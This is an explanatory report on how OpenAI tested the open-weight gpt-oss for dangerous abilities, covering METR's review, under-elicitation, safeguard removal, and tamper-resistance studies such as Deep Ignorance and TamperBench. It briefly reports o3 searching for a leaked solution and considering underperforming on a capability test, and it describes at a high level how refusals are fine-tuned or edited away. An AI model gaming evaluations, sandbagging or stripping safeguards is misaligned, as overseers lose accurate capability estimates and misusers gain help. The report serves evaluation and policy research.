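In its last urgent request, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed, and for the reasons behind them. It also asked why ProtocolQA was part of the assessment. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA measured an ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure. On the criteria, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the final determination is "a holistic process" based on evaluation results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors.

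After the paper came out, METR raised the matter again. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR therefore rates the recommendation as only partially addressed.

Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results. A developer that has spent months on a model will be tempted to decide afterwards that a worrying score isn't so worrying, and a threshold set in advance makes this harder. A private threshold still gives the developer some protection against fooling itself, but it gives outsiders almost no protection because they can't check what the threshold was, when OpenAI chose it, or whether it changed.

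On the Tacit Knowledge evaluation, whether the models beat the experts depends on the choice of baseline. Both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 scored above the individual expert at the 80th percentile but below the experts' consensus. METR seems to have used the lower baseline when it counted three evaluations on which o3 beat the experts. Whether these models passed therefore depends on OpenAI's criteria, and more testing would not settle it.

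In the model card, OpenAI gives the 80th-percentile expert score as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. It doesn't give a rule for combining the evaluations, so readers can't tell what would happen to a model that passed most of them and narrowly failed one or two.

Holistic judgement can be a reasonable way to decide, because a mechanical pass mark on proxy evaluations could misclassify a model for reasons that have little to do with danger. People can also weigh facts that the scores leave out, such as the fact that gpt-oss can't process images. METR accepts that this approach is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, under which test results inform a decision that also reflects judgement. Holistic judgement can also be combined with indicative thresholds. But outsiders need to see the reasons for a decision that depends on judgement, and OpenAI published its Safety Advisory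 Group's conclusion without the marks the group measured the model against.

METR would prefer that developers publish defined thresholds and not change them for each new model. It concedes that this is difficult when new benchmarks join an assessment, as TroubleshootingBench did here. As a compromise, developers could update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI would lose very little by doing this, because a pass mark on a test is of no obvious use to someone trying to make a weapon, and OpenAI has already published one.

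METR's complaint is modest. OpenAI had asked it to judge only whether the justifications for the thresholds were clear and whether OpenAI had elicited the supporting evidence properly, not whether the justifications were valid. Even if OpenAI had fully addressed the complaint, someone else would still have had to judge whether the thresholds were set at the right level.

The disagreement probably also explains a small difference in the count. METR says OpenAI reported incorporating 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8. OpenAI lists the criteria for High among the things it clarified in the appendix to the model card. If OpenAI counted that recommendation as adopted and METR did not, the two totals agree, although neither organisation gives this as the reason.

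### What the other reviewers recommended

The model card combines the advice of all the reviewers without identifying who made each recommendation. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

OpenAI's totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, leaves SecureBio and Kang with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions and counted one as urgent because a second reviewer rated it urgent.

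On reviewers' recommendations, OpenAI improved its biology tests by adding TroubleshootingBench, replacing an outdated set of virology questions with the latest version, and describing its human experts and baselines in more detail. It also followed a recommendation to run a cybersecurity trial with a choice among several next steps. Reviewers had also asked for a check that the fine-tuning was performing as well as it could. OpenAI did this by consulting its own researchers about the best training settings, so outsiders still have to rely on the company's own assessment.

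OpenAI explained why it declined three urgent recommendations. These presumably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR considers all six of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed.

Reviewers suggested using best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and a selection step keeps the best, in all the evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in some other experiments and expected limited gains from repeating everything. Its cybersecurity results support this, since a similar method added little there. The case is weaker for biology, because a majority vote on multiple-choice questions doesn't show how well a good judge could pick the best of twenty different diagnoses of a failed experiment.

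Another proposal, which OpenAI also rejected, was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test gave a unique safety signal despite its limits, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. The argument is sound, but OpenAI also had an interest in keeping ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other evaluations METR counted and this was the one established test that OpenAI's models failed. Adding TroubleshootingBench, on which every model also scored below the expert threshold, makes the verdict less dependent on ProtocolQA.

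The third proposal dealt with attackers who use open and closed models together. Someone could put most questions to a stronger closed model and turn to gpt-oss only when the closed model refused. As OpenAI describes it, the recommendation was to count each refusal as zero and calculate a combined score to show how well an open model could fill the gaps. OpenAI replied that closed models already answer nearly all of its test questions, because the questions are harmless, and that only Gryphon draws refusals. The combined score would therefore show little about real malicious tasks. This is a fair description of the tests, but also a serious limitation, because a model that never refuses may be most useful to an attacker on the kinds of requests that harmless questions don't cover. OpenAI could at least have tried the calculation on Gryphon.

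The model card does not describe the other eight recommendations that OpenAI did not act on. Reviewers rated none of them highly urgent, but listing each with a one-line explanation would have let readers judge whether the 14-day limit had excluded anything important.

### What a review can establish without repeating the test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, calls this kind of assessment a methodology review, in which reviewers examine how a developer tests its model but do not run the tests themselves. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI's plan had obvious gaps and whether the published paper showed that OpenAI had filled them. It found that OpenAI had largely done so, with the criteria for High as the main exception. The review is also good evidence that outside criticism affected the experiment, because the training data and evaluations changed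 afterwards.

The review can't confirm that the scores are correct, or that OpenAI tried as hard as it says it did. Even a sensible plan can be carried out badly, for example if the training settings are wrong or the software connecting the model to its tools keeps failing. METR would have needed at least the transcripts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss to look for such problems. Peer review has similar limits. ICLR accepted the paper by Wallace and colleagues for its 2026 conference, but referees generally work from what authors submit and rarely repeat an experiment of this size.

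Reviewers can examine more of the evidence without running tests themselves. When METR reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, which covers the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own AI models, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and an internal team's draft critique, answered questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. Similar access at OpenAI might have let METR see the thresholds for High and check whether the company had applied them, even if METR could not publish the numbers.

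Unlike METR, SecureBio ran its own tests on the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Outside testing of this kind can catch mistakes in how a developer measures a model, but SecureBio's results still depend on OpenAI's training. If OpenAI had failed to bring out some ability, SecureBio would have tested a weaker model than a skilled attacker could make. The published outside results also cover only biology, so readers have only OpenAI's own scores for cybersecurity.

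An independent team would have to fine-tune gpt-oss with its own data and methods to find out whether the training itself fell short. Anyone can try this because the model's weights are public, unlike those of closed models. But no one can repeat OpenAI's test exactly without its training system and private datasets. If another team's version scored much higher on comparable tests, that would show that OpenAI had underestimated the risk. A lower score would be much harder to interpret, because the team might have had less money, worse data or weaker training software than OpenAI.

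## Do the tests find the most a model can be made to do?

A successful attack proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because someone with better data or more patience might succeed. OpenAI wanted to estimate the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss, but could measure only the highest scores its own methods reached.

A short inequality makes the difficulty clear. Let T be the set of attacks that the tester tries, A the set that real attackers could use, and s(a) the model's score on a test of dangerous ability after attack a. If attackers can do everything the tester did, then:

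max s(a) over T ≤ max s(a) over A

The worst case a test measures is a lower bound on the true worst case. Each new method the tester tries may raise this bound, but it can't become an upper limit, however many attempts fail to raise it. Under-elicitation is a test's failure to reach a capability that a real attacker could reach.

For a model with published weights, A is very large. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists many ways besides fine-tuning to get past safeguards built into the weights, including merging the model with others, deleting some of its weights, and steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs). OpenAI relied mainly on further reinforcement learning. The framework calls adversarial fine-tuning tests "a necessary step" before an open-weight release, which is a weaker claim than calling them sufficient.

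The inequality also depends on the scores being accurate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent's final score can be too high or too low. In one case it cites, o3 looked for a leaked solution that would have inflated its score, but failed to find it. In another, o3 considered underperforming on a capability assessment before it gave an honest answer. A tester has to read the transcripts to notice either behavior.

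### A test with a known answer

Testers seldom know a model's true maximum, so they can't tell how far short they fell. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, avoided this problem by starting with an ability they had already measured. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they used correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions related to hazardous biology. They used eight methods to train versions of the model to lose this knowledge, then attacked those versions to try to recover it.

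The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The most successful of five attacks that changed only the prompt raised the scores to between 27% and 39%. Attacks on the weights or the model's internal activity brought seven of the eight versions back to between 57% and 71%, so a tester who had tried only the prompt attacks would have wrongly concluded that most of their knowledge was gone. The eighth reached only 36%, and it often struggled to write fluent text.

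Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on 65 versions of the model, saved at different stages of training. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. They also used a private prompt attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 versions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompt attacks will achieve.

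Tampering results also helped predict which versions would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83, if the four included tampering attacks. In a smaller trial on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but there were too few models to establish a correlation.

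These findings are most useful for closed models, where an attacker may have nothing but prompts. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can also fine-tune it, so a developer needs to know whether other people's fine-tuning could achieve more than its own. In the experiment, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of all eleven attacks, which suggests that many attacks exploit similar weaknesses. But the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning differed considerably from the other attacks and from each other, so one team's fine-tuning result may be a poor guide to another's.

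The experiment is also better evidence about recovering hidden knowledge than about teaching new skills. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best tampering attack raised the score by one percentage point and the best prompt attack by five. Similarly, OpenAI's largest gain in biology came from ending refusals. However, Che and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on modest amounts of data, so they can't show what an attacker with a seven-figure budget might add.

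A developer could use the same design to check its own testers. It could suppress a known skill in a copy of the model, then ask a team that doesn't know the original score to recover as much of the skill as possible. If the team recovered only half, the low scores it measured on dangerous tasks would deserve less trust.

### What refusals hide in larger models

A test of the released version alone becomes more misleading as models grow. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models with and without their safeguards. They used Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each model they estimated "effective dangerous capability" with a simple product:

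effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers to harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The "safety gap" is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when the researchers remove the safeguards.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from below 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, and testing only those models would have shown almost no trend. For the altered models, the product rose with size. At 95% compliance,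 it would be 0.52 for a model with 55% accuracy and 0.81 for one with 85%.

The measure is crude, since a model that guessed at random and never refused would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it may also overstate the danger, because a model could be good at the harmless questions and worse at the dangerous ones. They studied only two model families and say that others would have to show the same pattern before anyone could generalise. But the pattern has a straightforward explanation, which is that larger models know more and refusals hide the difference.

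The way a tester removes the safeguards also affects the result. Fine-tuning the Llama models typically lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage in the larger models. A second technique, which edits the weights without training, left quality almost unchanged. The damage did not show up in multiple-choice scores, so a tester who relied on them could miss it. OpenAI was somewhat less likely to miss such damage because Gryphon required long written answers.

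Unlike OpenAI, Dombrowski and colleagues did not go on to train the models in a dangerous field, so a determined attacker might get further.

### More computing power and better tools

An attacker can also get more from a model without changing its weights. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to use more computing power when a model answers. The team, mostly from AISI, measured computing power in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They gave six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain between the usual token limit and the new one.

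| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

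The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in programming were small partly because the usual limits were already high. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where even a limit more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. Extra computing power evidently helps far more with some kinds of work than with others.

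Cybersecurity belongs with the first kind. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. The researchers counted a model as improving if it gained at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low bar, but the result still means the test had not found the most these models could do.

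One of the ten was o3, the model OpenAI compared gpt-oss against. If neither model had reached its maximum, the ranking might still hold, but the distance from High would be less certain. Rankings can also shift with the token budget, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher with more tokens.

Letting a model submit several answers raised scores on the five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers gave credit if any answer was right, and in half the trials they told the model whether it had succeeded. In trials without this feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. Extra answers probably help an attacker more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. A novice in a laboratory may not recognise the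 one good answer among ten, and may discover a wrong choice only when the experiment fails.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares how spending affects attack and defence. On the Cybench hacking challenges, success rose with the money and tokens spent on each challenge. On a test of defensive investigation, a larger budget did not ensure that the agent found the security records it needed to succeed.

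Better scaffolding, the software around a model, can matter as much as computing power. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on simulated office work. Without scaffolding, the agents lacked basic information about their surroundings, and 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps. With full scaffolding, the five best models completed between 53% and 63% of tasks. Scaffolding made far more difference than the choice among those five models.

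Office work is very different from attacking a network, and tools don't always have such a large effect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took tools away from agents working on cybersecurity tasks. Performance fell only slightly, because the agents generally found simple workarounds. Scaffolding seems to help most when it supplies something the model can't work out for itself. The trouble gpt-oss had with time limits in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests may be an example.

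None of these experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, so they can't show how far its scores fell short of the most it could do. They do show that a gap of ten points or more is possible on some tasks without retraining. The most a model can be made to do can also rise after release. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open models gained more dangerous ability when a more capable model supplied their training data.

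### Whether the scores track real harm

Even if testers found a model's highest possible score, they would not know how much harm that score represents. Dombrowski and colleagues say they know of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and that publishing one could be a security risk. Testers therefore use proxy evaluations, which may overstate or understate the danger.

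Question format is one possible source of error. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the real risks from a model's chemical, biological and cyber abilities, but leaves testing this to future work. The prediction is plausible for OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge evaluation, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than knowing what to do when cells start dying.

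The most direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to choose their own methods and materials. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off.

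The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

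Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that rate, someone with a 10% chance of success would have a 14% chance with AI. The interval includes a slight hindrance as well as a substantial benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they chose beforehand.

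The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit to novices, though its results make a very large one unlikely. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

For novices, proxy scores probably overstate how much a model helps. Leading models had already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, but novices with access to models did not complete many more experiments than those without. Participants struggled to get accurate answers about assembling DNA, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more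 did no better at growing cells.

gpt-oss did much better on Gryphon's written questions than on laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the troubleshooting scores are a better guide to what a novice could do. They also give some support to OpenAI's decision to rate o3 below High in biology, since a High rating requires that a model meaningfully help novices. The support is limited because participants could switch between models and the trial might have missed a moderate effect.

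The result can't be assumed to hold for trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers, so the same model might help them more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, possibly with a model's advice.

The trial also does not show what newer models can do. Participants had models from mid-2025, and nobody had fine-tuned those models to be as dangerous as possible or built special software to guide a novice through the work. People may also become better at using AI. The researchers warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", citing Wallace and colleagues. The trial measured what ordinary users achieved with ordinary products, whereas OpenAI tried to measure what an expert attacker could make the model do.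 A full assessment would need to combine the two by giving novices a model that experts had already retrained.

### What a low score is still worth

The inequality at the start of this section assumes that attackers can do everything the tester did. Most can't, because few have anything comparable to what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack". For someone with a few rented GPUs and public software, OpenAI's score may be closer to an upper limit than a lower one.

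Che and colleagues found a partial parallel, in that fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the weaker attacks available to someone who can only write prompts. They compare their approach to designing buildings for loads several times greater than expected. A developer can apply the same principle by testing with more money and skill than it expects attackers to have. A low score is then informative, though it can't rule out every attack.

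How strong this argument is depends on where the developer is ahead. OpenAI was ahead in training methods but not in expert data, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge was limited. The lead also shrinks as other people's tools improve after the release.

A developer should therefore want a wide margin between its model's score and the level that would cause alarm. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was 25.8 points below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA but only 10.7 below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. A 12-point gain, like the average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, would close the second gap and leave more than half of the first. Such gains may not carry over to laboratory troubleshooting, where OpenAI saw no improvement from majority voting. The margin probably needs to be wider in cybersecurity, because scores keep rising with computing power and an attacker can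 often tell at once which attempt has worked.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores across a range of computing budgets instead of at a single budget. Scores at small budgets show what someone with few resources could do, and scores at large budgets show what a wealthy group could do. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the tester has not yet found the model's limit, even if the scores are low.

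## Tests of whether safeguards survive modification

If adversarial fine-tuning makes a model dangerous, the developer might still have a case for publishing the weights. The developer would have to show that the model's safeguards survive when other people retrain it, edit its weights or interfere with its internal activity.

In practice, this means showing that an attack would cost too much. Let s(a) again be the model's score after attack a, c(a) the cost of the attack, B the attacker's budget, and H the score at which the tested ability becomes dangerous. The safeguards are strong enough if:

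max s(a) < H, over all attacks with c(a) ≤ B

Testers can only find a lower bound for the left-hand side, as with any search for a worst case. They also have to choose B, which should be the budget of the most capable person willing to share the result rather than that of a typical misuser, because one skilled person can break the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the accounts that produced altered models also repackaged them, and three accounts made 52% of the copies, so someone who breaks a safeguard can already leave the distribution to others.

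### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One defence is to remove documents on dangerous subjects before pretraining, so that the model never learns about them. Training away a model's refusals only restores abilities it already had, so an attacker would have to teach a filtered model the missing subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safeguards survive modification. The researchers trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered the text for some of the models and left it unfiltered for another.

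The filter first searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology. The stricter version discarded every document flagged by this search, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

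O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

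O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the filtered subjects, going through the collection twice for a total of about 305 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, where a step is one update of the weights. They report that other people's attacks consistently break earlier defences within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

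This is a large improvement on earlier defences, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, whereas the attacker in OpenAI's test had a seven-figure budget. The attack's training text was less than 0.06% the size of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

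O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of finding good training text. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than these harmless stand-ins. The argument is reasonable when applied to an amateur, but a group with a seven-figure budget could afford to spend that much, if it had the expertise to choose the documents. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such data relates to the damage it can do.

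### When the model can look things up

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so the researchers combined it with filtering. An attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstracts defeated every defence they tried.

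This is a serious weakness for a model that can browse the web, as gpt-oss can. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool may add little, because a person could run the same search. That seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to find, compare and apply information from dozens of papers. A test of a filtered model should therefore give it a browser and, ideally, a library of the removed documents.

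The researchers also tried teaching models falsehoods about hazardous biology, hoping these would be harder to replace with accurate information than a simple lack of knowledge. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them better at guessing answers to biology questions.

Filtering works better against some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole scientific field can produce lasting ignorance, while removing toxic text or a narrow scientific topic does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen but no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago has also objected that a model without dangerous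 knowledge might fail to recognize when someone is using it for harm.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* processed only text, had no training as assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A larger model may learn more from each document the filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini found little effect from reducing the biology data. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how a developer filters the data. They add that model cards often omit how much data developers removed, which makes comparison difficult.

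### Training a model to resist changes

Other defences leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards harder to remove. A developer can simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that those attacks make less progress. The developer can also change how the model represents harmful requests internally, so that the model is less able to give a detailed answer even if it stops refusing.

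Developers of these defences have tended to report much better results than outsiders find. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues on this point. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack the defences, the best survive only several hundred steps.

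The concern goes back at least to 2024, when Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others published a paper on how to evaluate the durability of such safeguards. Qi had led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments on Llama 2. Hossain and colleagues cite the paper as an example of unreliable testing that led to "contested and overturned conclusions".

TamperBench is a public set of attacks, defences and tests meant to make results comparable. Hossain and colleagues used it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had already strengthened against attack. They tested nine threats, made up of six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one method that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. They tried 40 combinations of training settings for each fine-tuning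 method on each model, since an attack may fail only because the tester chose poor settings.

An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers then reported the worst result among attacks that left the model reasonably capable:

worst case = max h(a), over attacks with u(a) ≥ 0.9 u₀

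Here h(a) is the harmfulness score after attack a, and u(a) is the model's score after the attack on a test of general knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro. The original model's MMLU-Pro score is u₀. The condition excludes attacks that lower the MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth of its original value. Without this condition, the version of one Qwen model with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would probably have been of little use.

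All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, but by less. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so larger models don't appear to be safer. Some of the smallest models scored lower, mainly because their harmful answers were of lower quality, not because they refused more often.

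The defended Llama models did little better than the original. TAR, a defence that simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised TAR's score to 24%. TAR's measured benefit depends on the grader. With a second automated grader, the TAR model's average harmfulness under malicious attack was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. That would be a substantial improvement, though still with a large loss of general ability.

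Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving general ability.

Published claims may have been so optimistic partly because a developer who tests a defence only against a weak attack can honestly report success. In one further experiment, the researchers weakened an attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its training data harmful. A defence called Booster, with settings chosen to resist this attack, cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack raised the score of every defended model they tested to at least 0.82.

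TamperBench measures whether models keep refusing, and Hossain and colleagues did not use it to evaluate data filtering. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the team that built the models, but the team has published them, so other researchers can attack them with better data and larger budgets.

### Altered models in circulation

Removing refusals has become routine outside the laboratory. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, according to the newspaper's article, which The Irish Times also published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that, by his own figures, people had used it to make more than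 3,500 altered models since its release the previous year, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

10a Labs offers some independent support for his account. It found that people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. By early 2026, the tool produced just over half of new altered models.

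Other counts support this. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, puts the number of models on the hosting site Hugging Face altered by one common technique at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating missing safeguards. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000. The counts probably differ because of how each defined an altered model and whether it included repackaged copies, so they don't form a single trend.

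Hosting sites have done little to reverse this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.52% of the altered models under its content policy. Stokel-Walker reports that the site took down one model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, while many others remained. Some companies now sell access to altered models, so customers don't have to run them themselves. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one such company, which offers altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3 for security testing and has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

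None of these figures measures actual harm. One person may download a model many times, and many people want one for fiction, sexual role-play or legitimate security work. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These labels describe the software's purpose and don't show that anyone used it successfully. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or roughly seven each, so most probably have few users. NPR found only anecdotal evidence of misuse, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used such a model to research explosives.

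The counts are also weak evidence of added capability, because removing refusals doesn't teach a model virology or make it a better programmer. Of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers and is far smaller than the larger gpt-oss. But people would probably remove a capable model's refusals too, soon after its release. A developer should assume that a version without refusals will be available within days, if not hours.

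### Whether resistance could justify a release

No defence described here could support a release rule for biology by itself. Data filtering comes closest, because useful help with a pathogen depends on specialised knowledge, and good material for retraining the model on that knowledge is hard to collect. But the main evidence comes from tests that used small models, multiple-choice questions and a low-cost attack. Filtering also fails when the model can read the missing material while answering.

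A government wouldn't need a separate rule to give developers credit for filtering. If filtering has made a model less capable, the model should score low even after testers adversarially fine-tune it on the kind of material the developer removed and give it a browser. A model that passes this test qualifies for release because it lacks the dangerous ability. A developer that relies on refusals is asking to publish a model that still has that ability, and the TamperBench results give governments little reason to agree.

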